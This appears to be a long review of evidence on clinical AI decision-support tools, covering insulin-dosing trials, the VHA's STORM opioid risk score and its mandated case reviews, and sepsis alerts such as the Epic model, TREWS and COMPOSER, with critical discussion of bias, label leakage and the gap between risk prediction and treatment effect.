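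The dosing rule is trained with three terms. The first favours doses that doctors gave and that worked out well, and the second favours doses that did well in simulation. The third keeps the rule close to real practice by penalising any difference between its dose and the doctor's. Without that penalty, errors in the patient model could lead the rule to choose doses that work only in simulation. The model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one test set and 2.3 mmol/L in another, more than a third of the width of the target range.

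The finished rule chose doses that differed from the doctors' by 1.1 to 1.2 units on average. This difference measures how closely the rule imitated the doctors, so a dose that improved on the doctor's would count as an error. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the result as better dosing than other models achieved. It is hard to show from records alone that a learned rule outperforms the people it learned from, and harder still for the intensive care systems described later.

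### The 2023 feasibility trial

Wang and colleagues next compared RL-DITR with 15 doctors, using doses set by three specialists as the standard. Over 226 injections, the software's doses differed from the standard by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for doctors with one to three years of experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven years and 0.95 for senior doctors. The three specialists came from a hospital that had supplied training records, so the software may have had an advantage in matching local habits.

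The team then used RL-DITR to treat 16 patients for up to five days. A doctor could adopt or reject each recommendation, and adopted 90.2% of them. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time spent below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed.

There was no control group, and these patients would probably have improved without the software, because they were in hospital to have their glucose lowered, ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted daily. When the researchers calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that dose adjustment by doctors would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, which is also how much it fell with the software.

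### A randomised comparison with senior doctors

The same hospital group's randomised trial tested a simpler system, iNCDSS. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, built it with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on insulin doses in the records of 3,275 patients. Because the trial tested a model that predicts doses from past practice, it can't show whether RL-DITR's reinforcement learning adds anything.

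*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-day randomised trial in 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. Software proposed insulin doses for 75 of them, and three endocrinologists, each with more than ten years of experience, chose the doses for the other 74. Every patient wore a glucose sensor, but neither patients nor doctors used its readings, so the readings gave an independent measure of the result.

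| Share of time at each glucose level | Software | Senior doctors | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| 10.1 to 13.9 | 15.7% | 18.2% | −2.5 (−6.3 to 1.3) |
| Above 13.9 | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| 3.0 to 3.9 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |

The researchers had set the non-inferiority margin at 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval was −2.7 points, or 39 fewer minutes a day, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It would also have done so with a margin of 3 points, so its result depends much less on a generous margin than that of the anaemia trial in Taiwan.

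To show superiority, the whole interval would have to lie above zero. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of 39 minutes a day in range to a gain of nearly two hours. Ying and colleagues suggest that outcomes are "possibly better" with the software, but the interval is weak evidence of that.

The software group also received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day against 30.2. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' starting doses, so it isn't evidence that the software dosed more efficiently.

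Nobody in either group had a glucose reading below 2.2 mmol/L. This is reassuring about common dangers but gives little information about rare ones, because a true rate of about 4% could still produce no events in 75 patients.

### Which patients the trial left out

Many of the hospital patients whose insulin is hardest to set could not take part. Ying and colleagues excluded pregnant women and people who had acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, psychiatric illness or surgery during their stay. The trial also did not cover patients on steroids, which can raise glucose sharply, or those whose glucose had risen because of acute illness. The registry entry, Fudan University's *Study to Assess the Efficacy and Safety of iNCDSS*, also excludes people whose type of insulin treatment changed in hospital and anyone the investigators thought unlikely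 to follow the protocol.

Doctors also made some of the harder decisions on the first day, when they chose which insulins each patient would have and when. The software then adjusted the doses.

Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital has since registered a trial, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, for 140 patients in wards where specialists do not usually manage insulin. It too excludes patients with severe infections or kidney disease, those taking more than a small dose of steroids, and those with a history of severe or repeated hypoglycaemia. Even a good result would leave the software largely untested in the patients most likely to be harmed by a wrong dose.

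### How often doctors changed a dose

Doctors reviewed the software's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). Patients were analyzed in their assigned group whatever the doctor decided, so the high acceptance rate could not make the results look better than they were, as it could in the dialysis studies. But with only eight refusals, the trial mostly tested the software's own doses. It can't show whether a doctor's review makes the system safer, or how many of the 752 approvals involved a careful check.

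Staff in Graz, Austria, changed doses more often. Aberer and colleagues studied GlucoTab, which calculates insulin doses from fixed rules, in 30 hospital patients. Nurses accepted 99.5% of its long-acting doses but only 85% of its mealtime doses. The changes were mostly small reductions, with a median of 2 units. A nurse may know that a patient feels sick or has barely eaten breakfast, which is a reason to change the mealtime dose rather than the long-acting one. However, Aberer and colleagues did not record why staff changed doses, and some may simply have been cautious about hypoglycaemia.

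Less experienced clinicians seem to benefit more from the advice. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians set doses for the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. Their doses differed from a specialist panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the software's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. Only the junior clinicians became significantly more accurate, though both groups became more confident. Everyone worked without help first, so practice with the cases may account for part of the gain. When the researchers deliberately gave wrong explanations in ten cases, the benefit shrank or reversed, especially among the juniors.

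### Where other insulin trials found a benefit

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven randomised trials in a search up to July 2026 for their review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Five involved type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, and mostly tested automatic pumps or dose calculators for patients. Only the iNCDSS trial tested advice given to hospital doctors. The reviewers found no consistent evidence that AI-assisted insulin systems outperform experts.

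They did not include a second trial of supervised dosing, which was run in Beijing. In *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 adults with type 2 diabetes to mealtime doses set by an algorithm under a doctor's supervision or by doctors alone. Median time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% without it. The interval for the difference ran from −6.0 to 10.9 points. Its lower end was within the trial's margin of 7.5 points but right at the limit of the 6-point margin used in Shanghai. Together, the two trials make it fairly likely that software can match specialists on short-term glucose control in selected patients.

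The most striking improvement in the review came from a system with much simpler dosing. Nayak and colleagues gave adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant to use at home. It asked for their morning glucose and adjusted their long-acting insulin by rules that clinicians had approved. Over eight weeks, 81.3% reached their glucose goal, compared with 25.0% under standard care. The assistant changed the dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians changed it 1.6 times. The trial was small, but the most likely explanation is that patients did better because their doses were adjusted often enough. Specialist wards already adjust doses every day, so software has less room to improve care there.

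Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that tools relying on users to accept advice had mixed results because users did not always follow it. In one type 1 diabetes trial, participants accepted 78.7% of doses from a calculator that adapted to them and 93.5% from an ordinary one, and their glucose control was no better with the adaptive calculator. Low acceptance could explain this, but participants may also have refused doses because the doses were wrong.

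### Why 24 doctors resisted advice that departed from guidelines

Doctors were much warier of software that proposed changing which drugs patients took. Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, tested a model from the Swiss company Metadvice that recommends drug combinations for outpatients. They showed 12 general practitioners and 12 diabetes specialists the records of 18 patients for whom the model's recommendations differed from current guidelines.

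For one group of patients, the model recommended replacing a GLP-1 drug, which lowers glucose and appetite, with an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. The doctors objected to the cost and possible side effects, and most general practitioners preferred to keep the GLP-1 drug and cautiously stop insulin instead. For a second group, the model recommended replacing insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. General practitioners found this useful but wanted to reduce the insulin gradually, and some thought the current dose was too high to stop. In the third group, doctors thought glucose was already too high for patients to stop insulin, and the general practitioners considered stopping it appropriate only in palliative care.

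Much of this disagreement comes from what the model left out. It counted a treatment as successful if it lowered long-term glucose in patients whose levels were raised and avoided weight gain in heavier patients, without considering cost or side effects. It also ignored drug doses, so it could recommend stopping insulin but not tapering it. Specialists were about as likely as general practitioners to accept its advice, so a lack of expertise probably wasn't the only reason for the doctors' reluctance.

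The evidence that doctors should have agreed with the model was weak. In past records, 22 of 34 patients (65%) whose treatment happened to match the model's advice met the goals, compared with 20 of 37 (54%) whose treatment followed guidelines. A difference that size could easily arise by chance, and the treatments weren't assigned at random. A doctor who follows such advice may also wait months to find out whether it was right.

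## Opioid risk scores and the review of long-term prescriptions

Opioids are painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. An overdose can stop breathing, and the danger is greater at high doses or alongside benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. People who take opioids for months become physically dependent, so stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal and make pain worse. A doctor reviewing a long-term prescription has to weigh the risk of continuing the drug against the risk of stopping it.

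The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, gave opioids to 651,000 veterans in 2001 and about 1.1 million in 2013, according to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*. The VHA began a national opioid safety programme in 2013 and later built the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) to find the patients at greatest risk.

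### From a score to a team review

STORM estimates the probability that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. It uses data from the medical record, such as opioid dose, mental illness, addiction, earlier overdoses and emergency visits. A dashboard shows the probability, a risk category from "low" to "very high", and the factors behind the score. It also lists measures that might reduce the risk, such as a suicide safety plan or a supply of naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), but it doesn't propose an opioid dose.

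The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that the model identified nearly twice as many patients who later had an adverse event as earlier methods did. But *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the model predicts less well for older, non-white or female veterans, and that its developers had updated it only once, with data from 2014 and 2015.

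In March 2018 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) ordered its medical centres to have a team from several disciplines review every patient rated "very high" risk by STORM, its opioid risk model. The team had to look at the patient's risk, prescriptions and existing safeguards, and record the review, but could decide what to change, if anything. In its *National Pain Newsletter* (2018), the VHA told staff to treat STORM as one part of a wider assessment.

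At first, "very high" meant the top 1% of scores nationally (a predicted risk above 16.56%). The VHA later widened the category to the top 5% (a risk above 6.09%). If the score is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 patients just above the lower threshold will go a year without an overdose or suicide-related event.

Reviews can lead to different advice. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Report to the Office of Special Counsel* (2026) describes the pain board in Oklahoma City, which also carries out that centre's STORM reviews. In two meetings in autumn 2025, the board discussed six patients on long-term opioids. It recommended tapering (gradually reducing the dose) for two, referred one to a pain pharmacist, and advised switching one from morphine to buprenorphine, a safer opioid. It did not recommend reducing the dose for the other two. The investigation also found that many primary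 care staff there were unfamiliar with tools such as STORM more than seven years after the mandate.

### Did mandatory review save lives?

VHA researchers used the change of threshold to run a stepped-wedge trial in all 140 medical centres, in which every centre eventually got the new policy, but on a randomly assigned date. All centres started with the 1% threshold in April 2018 and switched to 5% in either February or August 2019. The trial covered 44,042 patients with scores between the two thresholds, who came under mandatory review only once their centre had switched. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days.

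| | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 |
| Team review recorded | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Any serious adverse event recorded | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The odds of death were 22% lower under the 5% threshold (95% interval 6% to 35%), after adjustment for month, medical centre and patients' characteristics. The odds of a recorded adverse event, such as an overdose, a fall or a suicide attempt, did not differ significantly.

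The estimated fall of about a fifth in deaths comes entirely from statistical adjustment, because the raw death rates were almost the same. It would also be a surprisingly large effect for a policy of holding meetings. Some adjustment was necessary because patients under the 5% threshold always entered after the trial began, and the researchers stopped following control patients when their centre switched, which left less time to observe deaths. The result held when the researchers defined the groups differently, but it still depends on a statistical model making those corrections properly.

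The researchers also added deaths as an outcome only after the trial had started, and called the analysis exploratory. They reasoned, sensibly, that a patient who sees more doctors after a review may have more falls and overdoses recorded, whereas the VHA learns of deaths either way. This could explain why recorded events did not decrease. It also means the trial has no direct evidence of fewer overdoses.

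The effect seems too large to come from the additional recorded reviews alone. The wider threshold led to about 26 more reviews per 100 patients. At the control group's death rate, fewer than two of those 26 patients would have died during follow-up. Lowering the odds of death by 22% across all 100 patients means preventing about 1.4 deaths, so the reviews would have had to prevent roughly four-fifths of the deaths expected among the patients reviewed. The teams may have chosen the patients at greatest risk, or the policy may have helped patients without a recorded review. The true effect may also be much smaller than 22%.

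### Which part of the programme could have worked?

Patients under the wider mandate received more safeguards, such as naloxone, prompt follow-up, drug screening and addiction treatment, than the others did, by an average of 0.5 per patient. Extra contact with the health service may have caught other illnesses. Doctors may also have prescribed differently because of the risk label, which went from "high" to "very high" for a patient with a predicted risk of 8%, without any change in health. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

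The trial also can't show whether any benefit came from the prediction model. Doctors in both groups could see STORM's scores, so the comparison was between reviewing more patients and reviewing fewer. Teams that picked patients by a simple rule, such as a high dose plus an earlier overdose, might have done as well. The 1% of patients with the highest scores, for whom the model is presumably most useful, were excluded from the comparison because they were always subject to review.

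Threatening centres with extra oversight doesn't seem to have helped. *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) compared centres that faced extra oversight if they completed too few reviews with centres that faced no such threat. The threat did not reduce adverse events or deaths, and the centres without it completed more reviews.

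A second analysis of the same trial points towards harm. Rastegar, in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, summarises its results for 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). About 1.4% died within 90 days, and the odds of death were 1.7 times as high at centres with the wider mandate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 2.87, so the odds could be only slightly higher or nearly three times as high. Patients were included whatever their STORM score, and many probably never had a team review.

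Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds of death were 5.9 times as high as among control patients. Rastegar suggests that rapid withdrawal of the drugs and too little support for newly diagnosed patients may explain this. That fits what doctors know about withdrawal, but patients who die soon after a diagnosis also have no later prescriptions, so some patients are in this group because they died. The overall increase does not have this problem, so it is a better reason to worry that the mandate may endanger some patients even if it helps others.

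### The danger of cutting the dose

According to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the clinical guideline that the VHA follows warns against forcing patients to reduce their opioids, even though this may seem the obvious response to a doctor who sees "very high risk" beside a prescription. Forced tapering can cause withdrawal, worse pain, depression and suicide attempts, and can lead patients to use other drugs.

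Studies of deaths after opioid dose cuts have had mixed results. *Report of Preliminary Results* (Krebs, Clothier and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 207,204 veterans who had taken opioids for at least six months in 2016. Over a year, patients whose dose fell by at least half had a death rate 23% higher than those whose dose stayed about the same. Death rates after smaller cuts were no different overall, but were 10% higher among patients who started on the largest doses. Suicide rates did not clearly differ, but with only 208 suicides, the study could have missed an increase of up to a third after large cuts.

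The raw death rates in the large-cut and unchanged groups were nearly equal, at 4.3% and 4.4%. This comparison is misleading because patients have to survive long enough to have their dose cut. To correct for this, Krebs and colleagues counted patients under both courses of treatment until their prescriptions no longer matched one of them. They then dropped those patients from that course and gave extra weight to similar patients still counted under it.

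Nearly all the extra deaths were among patients whose supply had stopped at some point. Their death rate was 33% higher than that of the unchanged group, while the rate for patients whose dose fell by at least half but never to zero was 3% higher. This difference is uncertain evidence for gradual reduction, because more than half of those who stopped soon started again, so many may have had a gap in supply rather than a planned taper. Patients who are in hospital or dying may also stop collecting tablets from an outpatient pharmacy. Krebs and colleagues add that doctors often cut opioids because of misuse or sedation, which raise the risk of death and are poorly recorded.

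Sabety, Neprash and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Clinical and healthcare use outcomes after cessation of long term opioid treatment*. They studied patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, whose doctor had stopped practising, for example by retiring or dying. A doctor's retirement has little to do with whether a particular patient is misusing the drug. According to Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?*, the researchers compared 48,079 such patients with the same number whose doctor had stayed. Suicide attempts and hospital visits rose for several months, but overdoses and deaths did not change significantly.

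Sabety concluded that stopping is "far less harmful than previously thought". The study is good evidence against the largest estimates of harm, but a rise in suicide attempts is serious even if temporary. The study's estimate also includes the effect of losing a doctor. Some patients will have found another prescriber, which would make the effect of losing the drug look smaller. Others may have suffered from losing the rest of their care.

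The speed of tapering and the support patients receive probably matter. *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain* cites an analysis from Vermont in which faster discontinuation was associated with more opioid-related emergency visits and hospital stays. In its own sample, only five of 237 patients whose opioids were stopped reported starting medication for addiction within a year, though not all of them would have needed it. In the VHA's newsletter, one doctor recommended reducing the dose by 5% to 20% at a time, at a pace agreed with the patient, and pausing when the patient's life was going badly, but no trial result supports those percentages. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) notes a lack of research on how fast to taper.

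### Why an accurate score does not choose the treatment

A risk score estimates the chance of an event *Y* for a patient with characteristics *x* under the care such patients usually receive:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *x*)

A doctor deciding whether to change treatment needs a different quantity, the change in risk that would result:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *x*, new treatment given) − *P*(*Y* = 1 | *x*, current treatment continued)

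Past records supply the first quantity fairly directly. The second needs a randomised trial, or a convincing correction for confounding by indication. Two invented patients show how far apart the answers can be:

| Chance of overdose or suicide attempt within a year | Man with two past suicide attempts | Woman on a high dose plus a sedative |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 8% |
| Opioid dose halved at once | 26% | 10% |
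| Slow, agreed reduction of both drugs | 20% | 4% |
| Psychiatric care and a safety plan | 12% | 8% |

Even if the score were perfectly accurate for both patients, a doctor who responded by halving their doses would harm them both. A clinic with room for one more patient in a tapering programme should choose the woman, although her score is less than half the man's. The man needs psychiatric care, and his opioid dose is largely irrelevant.

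Some of the facts that raise a risk score, such as a past overdose, cannot be changed, and changing others may not make the patient safer. The link between dose and overdose, for example, may partly reflect how ill the patients on high doses are. If so, cutting the dose can lower the score while the patient's real risk rises. A hospital that judged its programme by falling scores or doses would miss this increase in risk.

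The Oklahoma City investigation partly shares this weakness. It treated a 59% fall in the number of veterans on long-term opioids between 2016 and 2025, and a 70% fall in the number on high doses, as successes. It found no patient harm from doctors' opioid prescribing, but those falls alone don't show whether the patients who came off the drugs did well. The centre's policy also required doctors to taper every patient with a confirmed positive test for illegal drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the guideline's advice to plan tapers with the patient.

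### Patients who say a score cost them their treatment

The strongest complaints concern NarxCare, a commercial product that shows doctors and pharmacists an overdose risk score between 0 and 999. It calculates the score from state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. McElfresh and colleagues cite reporting in *Wired* by Maia Szalavitz on patients who said its use had harmed them. They also cite research in which some clinicians used the underlying prescription data to justify refusing treatment or dismissing patients from a practice. A pharmacist who believes a misleadingly high score may decline to fill a prescription, leaving the patient in pain or withdrawal.

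The manufacturer says in its marketing material that the scores are meant only for "raising awareness" and not as a basis for clinical decisions. This is less convincing because its user guides recommend specific actions for different ranges of the score. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of how well the score predicts opioid-related harm, all based on patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score did about as well as simple lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested how its use affects patients, so there is no count of refusals against which to check the complaints or the company's answer.

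McElfresh and colleagues present STORM as the better example because the VHA defined its purpose and ran a trial. Several of them worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the contrast is fair. STORM brings in a team and a list of supportive measures before a score changes a prescription, so clinicians have options other than refusing to prescribe.

Some doctors have their own reasons to refuse to renew an opioid prescription. The Oklahoma City investigation began with a whistleblower who reported feeling pressured to renew opioids for colleagues' patients when required checks were missing. Managers replied that the covering doctor should write a short "bridge" prescription while staff completed the checks. This protects the patient from sudden withdrawal without committing the covering doctor to long-term treatment.

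### The mPROVEN trial in Pittsburgh

Team reviews take time that most primary care practices don't have. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a less time-consuming approach in 181 practices of UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh. Each week, a machine-learning model estimates patients' risk of an overdose in the next three months. Patients count as at elevated risk if they score above the cutoff for the top 7.5% of patients in the model's training data.

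The researchers randomly assigned practices to usual care, an unobtrusive flag in the record of each patient at elevated risk, or the flag plus prompts. One prompt contains a preselected naloxone order. Doctors also see prompts to give a written reason when they start an opioid, order more than the equivalent of 50 mg of morphine a day, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine. They can dismiss the prompts. No practice gets the prompts without the risk score, so the trial can't show whether machine learning improves on prompting doctors about every patient who takes opioids.

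The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3 after four months, with one point each for an active naloxone prescription, an opioid dose no higher than 50 mg, and no overlap with a benzodiazepine. Gellad and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that, under usual care, 90% of patients would already meet the dose criterion and 94% the overlap criterion, but only 12% the naloxone criterion. They expected the flag and prompts to raise the naloxone figure to 20.7% and the others by less than three percentage points each. A positive result would therefore probably mean mainly that more patients had naloxone at home. That would be worthwhile, since naloxone can save a life without any change to the patient's pain treatment.

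A weakness of the outcome is that a doctor can improve the score by stopping a long-term prescription overnight, because a patient who receives no opioids automatically gets both the dose and the overlap points. The trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses, but its secondary outcomes include emergency visits and hospital stays for any cause, which might reflect some of the harm from abrupt stopping. The main group of 798 patients was complete by May 2025, and Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027.

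## Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids.

Doctors can take weeks to decide how to respond to an opioid risk score, but sepsis can become life-threatening within hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Early signs such as a fast pulse, fever or confusion have many other causes, so hospitals use software that recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour.

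An alert usually leads staff to take blood cultures, which show whether there are bacteria in the blood, and to measure lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. They may also start antibiotics or change the ones a patient is already taking. A false alarm can lead to needless tests and drugs, and it takes staff away from other patients.

### Three alerts and the people who answer them

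The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the records software of Epic Systems, which serves 54% of US patients, according to a company statement cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, came from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and COMPOSER from the University of California San Diego. The three differ in who has to respond:

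| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert | Each hospital decides | A doctor or other clinician who can prescribe | A nurse in the emergency department |
| Possible answers | Each hospital decides | Confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis | Answers include "no infection suspected" and a promise to notify the doctor immediately |
| What follows | The hospital's own sepsis protocol | The same clinician orders tests and treatment | The nurse calls a doctor, who orders tests and treatment |

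All three systems produce risk scores, and the clinician chooses the treatment. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more on the Epic model set off an alert, a threshold within the company's suggested range of 5 to 8.

COMPOSER has an unusual safeguard against false alarms. Before it scores a patient, it checks whether the patient's data resemble its training data. If they don't, it labels the case indeterminate and sends no alert. Taj and colleagues report that COMPOSER caught 80% of sepsis cases, that about one alert in five was correct, and that each nurse received 1.65 alerts a month. At that rate, nurses are much less likely to develop alert fatigue than the doctors in the drug-alert studies, who saw warnings all day.

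### How the first Epic model learned from clinicians

Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan. The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

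These figures describe a version that Epic has since replaced, but a later study at the same hospital raised a problem that affects many prediction models. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured the model's accuracy three times, each time using only the scores from before a certain point:

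| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the AUROC is no better than chance, and 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same proportion as among all patients. So an alert at that stage gave the clinician no useful information.

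The model had probably learned to detect what clinicians do when they suspect sepsis. For example, a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so its score jumps at 10:20 and triggers an alert. At 11:00 a blood test shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Anyone who checks the records later will find that the alert came 40 minutes before the recorded onset of sepsis, even though the doctor had suspected it 20 minutes before the alert.

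Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It was possible in 85% of the sepsis stays they studied, because clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Leakage also affects training. Antibiotics and blood cultures predict sepsis very well, so a model trained to predict sepsis will rely on them if it can, even though a warning based on them is useless to a doctor who has just ordered them.

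Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from how little the record contains in the first hours of a stay.

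Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which may also have made the model look slightly worse than it was. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had more time to reach a high score by chance. This could help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5, but a model that clearly detected sepsis before doctors did should have scored much higher than 0.47.

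Clinicians' suspicions also enter the data in a second way, which is harder to remove. Under Sepsis-3, a definition widely used in research, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may therefore be recorded as not having had it. If a model flags that patient, researchers will count the alert as a false alarm. A test against past records can thus undervalue a model in the cases where it would help most. Fixing this requires doctors to read the charts, as they did for the ward patients in Pulick and colleagues' study.

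### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

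The new version also did well before clinicians had acted, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 on scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, it typically reached the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the problem Kamran and colleagues found. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

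But a high AUROC is easier to achieve when most patients are obviously not septic. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. In about two-thirds of the 198,494 visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, among whom septic and non-septic patients are much harder to tell apart. It was also 0.75 for scores recorded before the first lactate order, but excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference.

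The results also depend on which definition of sepsis researchers use. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 1.2% did under the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under Sepsis-3, the new version would have caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The old model caught 33% of cases, with about eight patients assessed for each one found.

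A hospital can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because those patients became septic within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The model gives no usable score that early, so some of the sickest patients depend entirely on a nurse or doctor noticing them.

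When Wong and colleagues checked each high score separately, sepsis followed only 2% to 4% of them within four hours. A nurse who checks for sepsis after every high score will therefore usually find none at the time, even in a patient who becomes septic the next day. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts, and they modelled an eight-hour gap. This would reduce interruptions, but a patient who got worse during the gap would not set off another alert.

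### TREWS and the alerts that doctors confirmed

The best-known claim that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from TREWS. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and Adams and colleagues analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Taj and colleagues report that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, adjusted for differences between the patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients also received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when clinicians dealt with the alert promptly.

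All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, rather than hospitals with TREWS to hospitals without it. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, which creates the same selection problem as their choice of which doses to accept in the dialysis studies. Quick confirmation may also be more common on wards with enough staff, where patients get better care anyway.

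Some of the bias could make the benefit look smaller, because doctors tend to respond fastest to patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk of bias as serious, the worst rating they gave any of the three non-randomised studies in their review. Even if the whole 3.3 points came from faster treatment, some doctors would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without an alert. The result supports treating sepsis early, which few doctors dispute, but it is weak evidence of how many lives TREWS saved.

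### COMPOSER before and after a language model

The main COMPOSER study avoids this problem because it includes patients regardless of the nurse's answer. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, before and after the alert was introduced. They used the earlier trend to estimate how many would have died without it, adjusting for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were. Taj and colleagues report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

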